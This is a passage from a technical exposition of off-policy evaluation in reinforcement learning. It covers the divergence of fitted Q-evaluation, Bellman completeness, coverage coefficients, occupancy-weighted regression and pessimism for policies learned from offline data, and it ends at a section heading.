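The third cause, training mismatch, comes from how the loss weights state-action pairs, and is separate from sampling error and missing data. Deep Q-learning draws transitions uniformly from the dataset, so its squared loss gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. Even with enough data, the fit may then be poor at pairs that are rare in the dataset but important for evaluating the target policy. Reweighting the loss towards the pairs the target policy visits can help only where the dataset contains those pairs. With a table, the weights make no difference, because each entry is fitted separately to the average of its own targets. They matter when pairs share parameters, because improving the fit at one pair can then worsen it at another.

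## Function approximation: shift error that more data does not remove

A tabular estimate requires data on every state-action pair that the target policy visits. When states are images or patient histories, hardly any state occurs twice. Evaluators therefore restrict their estimates to a class $\mathcal F$ of functions, such as linear functions of a few features or neural networks, so that data on one pair also inform the estimates at others. This sharing can create an error that depends on distribution shift and does not shrink with more data.

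### A backup followed by a projection

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) starts from some function $f_0$ in the class and repeatedly fits a new one to backed-up values:

$$f_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,f_{k-1}(s'_i,a')\Big)^2.$$

The regression targets at one state-action pair average to $(\hat T^\pi f_{k-1})(s,a)$. The squared distances from $f$ to these targets add up to the spread of the targets around their average, which no choice of $f$ can change, plus $n(s,a)$ times the squared distance from $f$ to the average. The regression therefore solves

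$$f_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\sum_{s,a}\frac{n(s,a)}{n}\Big(f(s,a)-(\hat T^\pi f_{k-1})(s,a)\Big)^2.$$

Each iteration applies the empirical Bellman operator and then projects the result onto the function class by choosing the closest member, with each state-action pair weighted by its share of the records. With unlimited data, $\hat T^\pi$ becomes $T^\pi$ and the shares become $d^D$, so $f_k=\Pi_D T^\pi f_{k-1}$, where $\Pi_D$ is the projection weighted by $d^D$. The behaviour policy therefore still sets the projection weights when there is no sampling error.

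For linear functions of $d$ features, FQE is still a plug-in method. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan and Wang, 2020) proves that FQE gives the same estimate as fitting a vector that predicts the reward and a $d\times d$ matrix that predicts the next step's features, then evaluating the policy in that fitted model. The matrix need not correspond to any transition probabilities, so the proof that $\hat T^\pi$ is a contraction in the tabular case no longer applies.

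### Divergence with unlimited data

FQE can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimization and a one-parameter linear class that contains $Q^\pi$. Jiang and Xie state this version of a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

In a two-state example, each state has one action, every reward is 0, and both states lead to state 2. The function class assigns the value $\theta$ to state 1 and $2\theta$ to state 2. The true values are 0, so $\theta=0$ represents them exactly. With only one action, the target and behavior policies are identical, so the shift comes from where the recorded transitions start. A share $\mu$ of them start in state 1.

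Backing up the current guess gives $2\gamma\theta$ at both states. The next parameter $\theta'$ minimizes

$$\mu\,(\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2+(1-\mu)\,(2\theta'-2\gamma\theta)^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\theta'=\gamma\,\frac{4-2\mu}{4-3\mu}\;\theta.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\mu=0.5$, each iteration multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08, so $\theta$ grows from 1 to about 2,200 after a hundred iterations. At this $\gamma$, the multiplier exceeds 1 whenever $\mu$ is above one third.

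The data cover the policy well by the measures of the previous section. A policy that starts in state 1 has an occupancy of 0.1 there and 0.9 in state 2, so with $\mu=0.5$ the largest density ratio $C_\pi$ is only 1.8. A table would converge to the right answer from the same data. FQE fails here because the two states share a parameter. The backup raises the value of state 1 from $\theta$ to $1.8\theta$ and lowers that of state 2 from $2\theta$ to $1.8\theta$, and one parameter cannot fit both targets. With half of the data at state 1, the regression raises $\theta$, which also raises the value of state 2 and therefore the next backup of state 1. If $\mu$ matches the occupancy of 0.1, the regression mostly fits state 2 and the multiplier is 0.924, so FQE converges.

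### Converging to the wrong value

Divergence is easy to notice, but FQE can also converge to a wrong answer if the class does not contain $Q^\pi$. Suppose state 1 pays a reward of 1 and everything else stays the same. The true values are then 1 and 0, which no $\theta$ can match. With unlimited data, the iteration's fixed point is $\theta=\mu/(0.4-1.2\mu)$, which is also the estimated value of a policy that starts in state 1.

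| Share of data from state 1 | Multiplier per iteration | Estimated value (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.924 | 0.36 |
| 0.18 | 0.947 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.987 | 7.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.999 | 82.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.08 | diverges |

A policy with rewards between 0 and 1 is worth at most 10 at this discount, but one of these estimates is 82.5 even without sampling error. The estimate is still incorrect when the data distribution matches the occupancy.

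The second row is exact, even though $Q^\pi$ is outside the class, because the density ratio belongs to the class. The same holds for any linear class. At the fixed point, the regression leaves a Bellman error $f-T^\pi f$ whose product with any function in the class averages to zero over the data. By the telescoping identity, the error in the policy's value is the data average of the density ratio times this Bellman error, divided by $1-\gamma$, so it is zero when the ratio belongs to the class. At $\mu=2/11$, which the table rounds to 0.18, the ratio is 0.55 at state 1 and 1.1 at state 2, the same one-to-two proportion as the functions in the class.

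The same property makes the additive decomposition from the previous section easy to interpret. If a linear class contains the constant functions, the average Bellman error over the data is zero at the fixed point, which leaves only the second term, the difference between the average Bellman errors under $d^\pi$ and $d^D$. This term is a shift error because it would vanish if the data followed the target policy's occupancy, and more records from $d^D$ would not reduce it.

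### Bellman completeness

Realizability, meaning that the class contains $Q^\pi$, is not enough for FQE, because each regression targets $T^\pi f_{k-1}$ rather than $Q^\pi$. If $T^\pi f_{k-1}$ lies outside the class, even a perfect regression cannot recover it. Since $f_{k-1}$ depends on the data, the standard remedy is Bellman completeness, which requires $T^\pi f$ to lie in the class for every $f$ in the class. Under this condition, with unlimited data, the projection leaves each backup unchanged and FQE inherits the contraction of the exact operator. The two-state class is not Bellman complete, because the backup of $(\theta,2\theta)$ is $(1.8\theta,1.8\theta)$, which lies outside the class unless $\theta=0$.

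In ordinary regression, enlarging the function class never makes the best approximation worse, but it can break completeness. With zero rewards, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding every multiple of $(1,2)$ gives the class that diverged, which is not complete, and adding all remaining tables makes it complete again. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that adding a single function can be enough to break completeness. An evaluator who sees a poor fit therefore cannot assume that a larger network will help.

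Some structures guarantee completeness. In a linear Markov decision process, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, so the backup of any function is also linear in those features. Jiang and Xie also describe a construction for cases where the true process is known to be on a finite list. The evaluator starts from any finite class, adds the backup of every member under every process on the list, and repeats this for about as many rounds as the effective horizon. The class becomes much larger, but the logarithm of its size grows only moderately.

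Given completeness, a finite class and independent transitions, each regression satisfies

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f_k-T^\pi f_{k-1})^2\big]}\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. Adding up the errors of finitely many backups then gives Jiang and Xie's error bound from the previous section with two changes. The coefficient $C_\pi$ becomes $C$, the largest ratio $d^\pi_t/d^D$ at any step, and stopping after $K$ iterations adds a term of at most about $\gamma^K V_{\max}$. The version with $C_\pi$ applies to a related method that looks for the function with the smallest squared Bellman error on the data. That method has to deal with the double-sampling problem, which arises because each record contains only one next state.

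Completeness rarely holds exactly. Suppose that for every $f$ in the class, some member of the class is within $\epsilon$ of $T^\pi f$ in root mean square over the data. The same argument then adds a term $\sqrt C\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound. With $C=4$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this term is 2 at any sample size. Distribution shift multiplies this approximation error just as it multiplied sampling error in the tabular case, but more data reduces only the sampling error.

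### Coverage within a function class

The density ratio treats every state-action pair as unrelated to the others, which is too pessimistic when a class connects them. Only functions of the form $f-T^\pi f$ need to carry over from the data to the target policy, and Jiang and Xie replace $C_\pi$ with the worst case over these functions:

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[(f-T^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f-T^\pi f)^2]},\qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f-T^\pi f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f-T^\pi f)^2]}.$$

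The second is never larger, because it lets errors of opposite sign cancel under the target policy. If the class is linear in features $\phi$ and complete, the Bellman errors are linear in $\phi$ as well, and

$$C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi\;\le\;\bar\phi^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\bar\phi,\qquad \bar\phi=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi],\quad \Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi\phi^\top].$$

The data then have to cover only one direction in feature space, the target policy's average feature vector.

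A dosing example shows how much this can help. There is one state, the reward is linear in the dose, and the data contain doses 1 and 2 equally often. The target policy always gives dose 3, so the density ratio is infinite, but with features $(1,\text{dose})$ the formula gives 10. The fitted line predicts the reward at dose 3 as twice the average reward at dose 2 minus the average at dose 1, which has ten times the variance of an average over $n$ records at dose 3. If the target policy instead gives doses 0 and 3 with equal probability, $C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi$ falls to 1 and $C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi$ is 9. An error in the slope makes one prediction too high and the other too low by the same amount, so these errors cancel in the policy's estimated value. That estimate is as accurate as if the data had come from the policy itself, although the individual predictions are not.

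These gains depend entirely on the function class. Suppose that the rewards at doses 1 and 2 are 0.3 and 0.6, but the effect levels off and dose 3 also gives 0.6. The line fits every record but predicts 0.9 at dose 3. At $\gamma=0.9$, FQE would value the policy of always giving dose 3 at 9, although its true value is 6. No record at doses 1 or 2 could reveal the mistake.

For linear classes, Duan and Wang proved that the error has this form and that no estimator can do much better. They define a chi-squared divergence restricted to the class,

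$$1+\chi^2_{\mathcal F}(d^\pi,d^D)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f]^2}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[f^2]},$$

which equals the expression $\bar\phi^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\bar\phi$ above. For a table, it is the second moment of the density ratio. Under completeness, and with data from independent episodes, the error of FQE is of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal F}}{n}}$$

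plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$. Their lower bound has nearly the same form for any estimator, biased or not, if the process has both high-value and low-value states that the behaviour policy reaches from everywhere with some minimum probability. The upper bound applies only once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $d/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is ten million for ten features at $\gamma=0.99$, before constants.

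An example in the paper has two absorbing states, with rewards of 1 and 0 per step. Their feature vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ under the target policy's actions, and $(z,1-z)$ and $(1-z,z)$ under the behaviour policy's. The data contain both states equally often, but the coefficient is $1+1/(2z-1)^2$, which is 5 at $z=0.75$ and 101 at $z=0.55$. At $z=0.5$ the behaviour policy's features are the same in both states and the coefficient is infinite.

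*Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* extends the restricted divergence to nonlinear function classes. Even without restriction to a function class, the chi-squared divergence can be finite when the density ratio is unbounded. For example, it is about 1.7 for two normal distributions with equal variance and means one standard deviation apart.

### Why realizability and coverage are not enough

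Two lower bounds, which define coverage differently, show that no algorithm can succeed with realizability and good coverage alone. FQE's need for completeness is therefore not just a result of its being a crude method.

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in $d$ known features and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Even under these assumptions, some processes with $H$ steps require on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to evaluate any policy.

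The construction has $m=d/2$ ordinary states at each step and one special state that the data never contain. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary states' vectors divided by $\sqrt m$, so under linearity its value is $\sqrt m$ times theirs. One action leads from every state to the next step's special state, so an ordinary state's value for that action is the special state's value one step later. Each step back from the end therefore multiplies the values by $\sqrt m$. At the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of $+1$ or $-1$, with a mean of either 0 or $m^{-H/2}$. A policy that starts in the special state has value 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With 20 features and 10 steps, the evaluator has to detect a mean reward of 0.00001, which takes around ten billion samples.

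On this process, FQE is unbiased but has exponentially large variance. Wang, Foster and Kakade also prove an upper bound for FQE when the class contains $Q^\pi$ but is not complete. The bound includes the product $\prod_h C_h$, where $C_h$ measures how far the features can shift in a single step. Completeness prevents this compounding, in which a factor of 1.1 per step becomes about 117 over 50 steps.

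With discounting, a policy's value can remain undetermined even with good feature coverage and infinite data, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues note, citing work by Amortila, Jiang and Xie. Suppose state 1 gives no reward and leads to state 2, which repeats forever with an unknown reward. The function class that assigns value $\gamma c$ to state 1 and $c$ to state 2, for any $c$, contains the true values whatever the reward is. Data from state 1 alone cover the class's only feature direction but are consistent with every $c$, and FQE returns whatever $c$ it started with.

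In both constructions the data lack a state that the target policy visits, so the failure could be due to the unbounded density ratio. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would be insufficient even with bounded density ratios, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it. In their construction the ratio is at most 16 for every policy at every step, and the class contains only two functions, one of which is the Q-function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as $S^{1/3}$, where $S$ is the number of states.

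The process starts with a choice between two actions, and the target policy takes the one that leads to a random member of a hidden subset of the intermediate states. From a state in the subset, the process moves with probability $p$ to a final state with reward 1 at every step, and otherwise to a final state with reward 0. From a state outside the subset, it moves with probability $q$ to a third final state, with reward $p/q$ at every step, and otherwise to the one with reward 0. All intermediate states therefore have the same value, so the subset cannot be identified from the value function. The data cover all intermediate states evenly but include no transitions that start from the third final state, so its reward stays unknown.

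In one case, half of the intermediate states belong to the subset, with $p=1/4$ and $q=3/4$. In the other, a quarter do, with $p=q=1/2$. In both cases, 1/8 of the recorded transitions from intermediate states lead to the state with reward 1, 3/8 to the third state and 1/2 to the state with reward 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, the target policy has value 2.03 in the first case and 4.05 in the second. The evaluator can tell the cases apart only by seeing the same intermediate state more than once. The proof shows that 5,000 records are too few to do so reliably when there are $10^{15}$ states.

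The extra coverage causes the difficulty, because it adds data from intermediate states outside the subset, which no policy ever reaches. Without those records, the evaluator could estimate $p$ as the share of intermediate transitions that lead to the state with reward 1. Completeness would not help either. Backing up a function from one case in the other gives different values inside and outside the subset, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible subset, and the logarithm of its size would be proportional to $S$.

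For a fixed number of states, enough records would eventually reveal the subset, so the lower bound concerns sampling error that shrinks impractically slowly, unlike the permanent error in the two-state example. The bound also depends on random transitions, since realizability and bounded density ratios are sufficient when all transitions are deterministic. The bound does not apply either if the data meet a stronger coverage condition due to Xie and Jiang, which requires that no state-action pair make any next state much more likely than it is in the data.

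### What whole trajectories add

The data in this construction includes unreachable states, which data from a real policy cannot. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for data distributions that policies can generate. They stack the hidden subsets in layers, with states outside one layer's subset leading into the next, so that the informative final state is reachable but extremely rare. The number of samples must then grow polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with either the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon. Both bounds assume the dataset consists of separate transitions, with no record of how they connect within an episode.

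Whole trajectories preserve this information. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, show that they make efficient evaluation possible if the Q-functions of all policies are linear in known features. Their method also needs to know the behaviour policy, and the density ratio must be at most $C_0$ for every policy at every step. The number of trajectories it needs for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is, up to logarithmic factors,

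$$\frac{C_0^5\,H^7\,d^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which does not depend on the number of states. With $C_0=H=d=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this is $10^{15}$, so the result establishes what is possible in principle and is no guide to how much data to collect.

These assumptions are hard to weaken. According to Tkachuk and colleagues, Jia and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the class contains only the target policy's Q-function, the number of trajectories must grow exponentially with the horizon. If the class contains every policy's Q-function but is not linear, the lower bound in terms of the number of states still applies.

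### Weighting the regression by the target policy's occupancy

Another approach keeps the separate transitions and changes the regression. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability of FQE to a mismatch between the distance the regression uses and the distance the Bellman operator shrinks. The regression uses the average squared difference over the data, which the Bellman operator does not generally shrink.

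It does shrink the average squared difference under the target policy's occupancy. Take two functions that differ by $h$. Their backups differ by $\gamma P^\pi h$, and by Jensen's inequality the average of $(P^\pi h)^2$ under $d^\pi$ is at most the average of $h^2$ one step later. The occupancy is a mixture of the starting distribution, with weight $1-\gamma$, and the occupancy moved one step ahead, with weight $\gamma$. The distribution one step later therefore never exceeds $d^\pi/\gamma$, which gives

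$$\|\gamma P^\pi h\|_{d^\pi}\;\le\;\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt\gamma}\,\|h\|_{d^\pi}=\sqrt\gamma\,\|h\|_{d^\pi},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{d^\pi}$ is the root mean square under $d^\pi$. Projecting onto a closed convex class in the same norm never increases a distance, so a backup followed by this projection shrinks distances by at least the factor $\sqrt\gamma$.

In the two-state example with evenly split data, a backup multiplies the root-mean-square distance over the data by 1.14, and the projection lowers this factor only to 1.08. When the distance is weighted by the occupancy instead, the factors are 0.936 after the backup and 0.924 after the projection, both below $\sqrt{0.9}=0.949$.

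To use the occupancy's norm with data from $d^D$, the evaluator multiplies each squared error in the regression by an estimate of the density ratio $d^\pi/d^D$ and leaves the regression targets unchanged. In the two-state example, the weights are 0.2 for records from state 1 and 1.8 for records from state 2. Van der Laan and Kallus define a slightly more general occupancy, which starts from the states in the data, with actions from the target policy, and has its own discount $\beta > \gamma^2$. The contraction factor is then $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ gives faster contraction but can make the weights more variable.

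With exact weights and unlimited data, the iteration converges to a fixed point. If $\beta=\gamma$, this fixed point is at most $1/(1-\sqrt\gamma)$ times as far from $Q^\pi$ as the best function in the class. Realizability therefore guarantees the right answer without completeness. If $Q^\pi$ lies outside the class, weighting still prevents divergence, but some error remains. At $\gamma=0.9$ the factor in the bound is 19.5, although the actual loss can be much smaller. In the example where state 1 has reward 1, the best function in the class is 0.31 away from the true values and the fixed point is 0.71 away, with an estimated value of 0.36 instead of 1.

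### The error that ordinary FQE keeps

With estimated weights $\hat w$, the analysis separates each regression's error into a statistical part, which shrinks with $n$, and a part proportional to

$$\Big\|\Big(\frac{\hat w}{w}-1\Big)\big(T^\pi f-\Pi_\pi T^\pi f\big)\Big\|_{d^\pi},$$

where $\Pi_\pi$ is the projection weighted by the occupancy. The first factor is the relative error of the weights. The second is the projection residual, the part of the backup that the class cannot represent. The product is zero if the weights are exact or if the class is complete.

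Ordinary FQE sets every weight to 1, so the first factor becomes $1/w-1$, which is the distribution mismatch. Collecting more data from the same behaviour policy changes neither this mismatch nor the residual, so the error persists. In the two-state example with evenly split data, $1/w-1$ is 4 at state 1 and $-0.44$ at state 2, and the residuals are $0.88\theta$ and $-0.05\theta$. Nearly all of the error comes from state 1, whose share of the data is five times its share of the occupancy and whose residual is larger. Estimating the weights replaces the fixed mismatch with an estimation error that can shrink with more data.

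The estimated weights don't have to be very accurate if the class contains $Q^\pi$, because the residual is zero at $Q^\pi$. In the two-state example with evenly split data, the correct weight for state 2 is nine times that for state 1, but any ratio above 2 makes FQE converge to the right answer. For linear classes, the weight error contributes to the bound in proportion to the distance between $Q^\pi$ and the class, as long as the weights are good enough to preserve the contraction. For smooth nonlinear classes that contain $Q^\pi$, the weight error enters the bound with a power greater than 1.

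With weighting, the statistical error grows with the square root of the largest weight, and weights close to zero can leave some directions in the class almost unconstrained. The proof also requires that the weights be estimated from separate data and that the class be convex, which excludes standard neural networks of fixed size. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest raising the weights to a power below 1 to moderate extreme values, though the weights then match the occupancy less exactly.

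Estimating the weights also requires a function class. The method uses the iteration from van der Laan and Kallus's *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, which repeatedly moves the current occupancy estimate one step ahead under the target policy and fits a new density ratio to the result. The exact update shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ratio by a factor of $\gamma$, and each fit minimizes the same kind of divergence. In FQE, the update and the projection use different measures of distance. The combined procedure needs one class that contains the density ratio, another that contains $Q^\pi$, and data that cover the target policy, but it does not need Bellman completeness.

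This does not contradict the lower bound for bounded density ratios. In that construction, the density ratio is zero at intermediate states outside the hidden subset, so a class guaranteed to contain it must include a function for every possible subset. The size of that class makes the problem hard. Occupancy weighting therefore helps in practice when the ratio is easier to model than the backups of every candidate Q-function.

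Van der Laan and Kallus tested the method on small problems where they could compute exact weights, including an adaptation of Baird's 1995 seven-state example. Weighted FQE stayed stable as the mismatch grew, while ordinary FQE converged slowly or diverged.

A second test used estimated weights in a version of CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. After each failure the process continued from a new state, and both policies chose every action with positive probability. Each of 50 independent datasets contained 25,000 transitions, and both discounts were 0.98. Ordinary and weighted FQE used the same transitions, function class and starting point. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error in the target policy's estimated value by 14.2%, from 6.000 to 5.148. The 95% confidence interval for the mean reduction was 0.611 to 1.087. Weighted FQE was more accurate on 44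 of the 50 datasets.

Weighting consistently reduced the error, but about 86% of it remained. The shift in this test was mild. The median effective sample size of the estimated weights was 76% of the dataset, which corresponds to a second moment of about 1.3, compared with 2.77 in the survival example. Because all the datasets had the same size, we cannot tell from this test how much of the remaining error more data would remove and how much comes from the function class.

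## When the policy was learned from the same data

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the target policy was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Often, though, an algorithm has learned the policy from the same data used to evaluate it. It favours actions with high estimated values, and some of those estimates are high only by chance. An estimator that is unbiased for every fixed policy can therefore overestimate the learned policy's value on average.

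### Selection turns noise into overestimation

Suppose a state has $K$ actions, the dataset contains 100 samples of each, and every action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each action's average reward is an unbiased estimate of its true value, 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a learner picks the action with the highest average, the expected value of that average is about 0.58 for $K=10$, 0.63 for $K=100$ and 0.66 for $K=1{,}000$, but the chosen action's true value is still 0.5. A policy that always takes an action chosen without looking at the data has the same density ratio as the learned policy, but its estimate is unbiased.

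The size of the bias follows from the argument behind Hoeffding's inequality. Let $Z_a$ be the error of the average for action $a$, with $n$ uses of each action and rewards in an interval of width $b$. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_a Z_a]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\max_a Z_a}\big]\;\le\;\sum_a\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Z_a}\big]\;\le\;K\,e^{\lambda^2b^2/(8n)}.$$

Taking logarithms and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives

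$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Z_a\big]\;\le\;b\,\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{2n}},$$

which is 0.11 for ten actions and 0.19 for a thousand. The bias shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as sampling error does, and grows only slowly with the number of candidates.

Unequal counts make the problem worse, because rarely tried actions have the noisiest estimates. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and has 1,000 records, while ten others give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and have ten records each. At least one of the ten has an average of 0.7 or more in about 85% of datasets, so the learner usually picks an inferior action and estimates its value at 0.7 or more.

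In a process with several steps, the overestimate also spreads to earlier states. Algorithms that learn a policy usually replace the average over the target policy's next actions with a maximum, so the backup becomes $r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')$. Suppose an endless chain of states each has ten of the coin-flip actions, all of which lead to the next state. With $\gamma=0.9$, every policy is worth 5, but the learned estimate averages about 5.77. Each state adds 0.077 before discounting, and these errors add up because nearly all have the same sign. For a policy fixed in advance, the errors at different states partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the estimate is only 0.115.

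Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe this accumulation with a recursion. Let $\zeta_k$ be the absolute difference between the $k$-th estimate and the optimal Q-function, and $e_k$ the absolute error that the $k$-th backup and regression introduce. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\;\le\;e_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

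Regression on the data never directly reduces $e_k$ at actions missing from the data, but the maximum can still select them. In a table, an unrecorded action keeps its initial entry. If that entry is 10 and the recorded actions are worth 5, every backup that bootstraps from that state uses 10. An online learner would try the action and discover the mistake, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out, but an offline learner cannot.

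### Bounds that hold for every candidate policy

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimated value in a class $\Pi$, and let $\pi'$ be any other policy in the class. The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ splits into three differences:

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi')\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi')-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is the ordinary evaluation error of a policy that can be fixed in advance. The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the overestimation of the learned policy. By the telescoping identity, it equals the average Bellman error under that policy's occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. This occupancy depends on the data, so nobody can check in advance that the dataset covers it.

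One remedy is to make the evaluation error small for all policies in the class simultaneously. For the method that minimizes the squared Bellman error, and under Bellman completeness for every policy, Jiang and Xie show that

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\big(\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C_\pi\big)\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Unlike the bound for one fixed policy, this bound includes the number of policies in the logarithm and uses the largest concentrability coefficient in the class instead of that policy's coefficient.

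The logarithm is often small. A million candidate policies add 13.8 to it. If the class contains every deterministic policy over $S$ states and $A$ actions, however, $\log|\Pi|=S\log A$, which brings back roughly the factor of $\sqrt S$ introduced by the L1 bound on the transition probabilities. If a method estimates the transition probabilities within a given class of models, its error bound depends on the size of that class but not separately on the number of policies, since the model estimate doesn't depend on the policy.

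Covering every policy is a much stronger requirement. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree where each sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has about a million end points. Under any data distribution, some end point appears in at most a millionth of the last-step records, so the policy that goes there has a ratio of at least a million. But if the transition probabilities factor through $d$ features, some data distribution keeps $C_\pi$ to at most $d$ times the number of actions for every policy, though an existing dataset may not follow that distribution.

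### Pessimism

If the learner replaces each estimate with a lower bound on the policy's value, the last bracket cannot be positive, so it does not add to the loss even when it is large in magnitude. The loss then depends only on how far the lower bound underestimates the value of $\pi'$.

With a single state, the argument takes three lines. Let $R(a)$ be the true mean reward of action $a$, let $R^-(a)$ be a lower confidence bound, and suppose that all the bounds hold at once. The learner picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound. For any other action $a'$,

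$$R(a')-R(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a')-R^-(\hat a)\;\le\;R(a')-R^-(a').$$

The first step uses $R(\hat a)\ge R^-(\hat a)$ and the second uses $R^-(\hat a)\ge R^-(a')$. The uncertainty about $\hat a$ has dropped out.

In the example with one well-tested action and ten rarely tried ones, Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over all 11 gives a margin of 0.055 for the well-tested action, which has 1,000 records, and 0.55 for each of the others, which have ten. Even a rarely tried action that succeeded in all ten tries would have a lower bound of only 0.45, while the well-tested action's is about 0.545, so the learner almost always picks the well-tested action. That action supplies 1,000 of the 1,100 records and has $C_\pi=1.1$, while each of the others has $C_\pi=110$, so requiring coverage of every action makes the error bound ten times larger.

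Pessimism can do poorly when one of the rarely tried actions is excellent. If that action's true mean were 0.9, the learner would probably still choose the action worth 0.6. The guarantee bounds the learner's loss relative to the excellent action by twice that action's margin, or 1.1, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound relative to the well-tested action is 0.11.

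With many steps, subtracting the error bound for $\pi$ from its estimated value gives a lower bound, but computing it requires $C_\pi$, which depends on the unknown transitions. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this computation. For each policy, the learner keeps every function in $\mathcal F$ whose estimated squared Bellman error is below a threshold, set so that $Q^\pi$ is kept with high probability. The lowest policy value implied by any kept function is then a lower bound on $J(\pi)$, and the learner picks the policy that maximizes this bound. Jiang and Xie show that the loss against any policy $\pi'$ in the class then obeys the same bound as for the unpenalized learner, with $C_{\pi'}$ in place of $\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C_\pi$, so only $\pi'$ needs coverage. The function class must contain $Q^\pi$ for every policy, so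 that the lower bounds are valid, and must be Bellman complete for $\pi'$, so that the lower bound for $\pi'$ is tight.

The original theorem also covers comparators that the data cover only partly, and it separates two kinds of error. Its first term, the on-support error, has the form above, with a chosen constant $C_2$ in place of $C_{\pi'}$. The second, the off-support error, is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\min_\nu\sum_{s,a}\max\big(d^{\pi'}(s,a)-\nu(s,a),\,0\big)\,\big(\Delta f-\gamma P^{\pi'}\Delta f\big)(s,a).$$

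Here $\nu$ ranges over distributions to which Bellman errors carry over from the data with a coefficient of at most $C_2$, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the surviving functions that give $\pi'$ its highest and lowest values. A larger $C_2$ shifts error from the second term to the first. The theorem holds for every $C_2\ge1$, so the algorithm doesn't need the best value of $C_2$ as an input.

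The survival example with no records of the target action isolates the second term. Any value from 0 to 10 for that action is consistent with the data, so $\Delta f=10$ there, and the term is $0.526\times(10-8.1)/0.1=10$ for any number of records. The pessimistic learner assigns the action a value of 0 and takes the other action, which is worth 0.5, so its actual loss is 4.76. The term vanishes if the data cover $\pi'$, or if the surviving functions agree well enough where the data do not cover it.

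A simpler kind of pessimism subtracts a margin from every backup. Xie and colleagues argue that this can be too pessimistic. In the coin-flip chain, subtracting two standard deviations at each step lowers the estimated value by 1, but two standard deviations of the estimated value itself are only 0.23. With function approximation, subtracting a margin at every state-action pair also requires a stronger form of completeness, because the lowered function may fall outside the class. For linear classes with few actions, applying pessimism only to the value from the starting state reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about the number of features.

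### How many records a table needs

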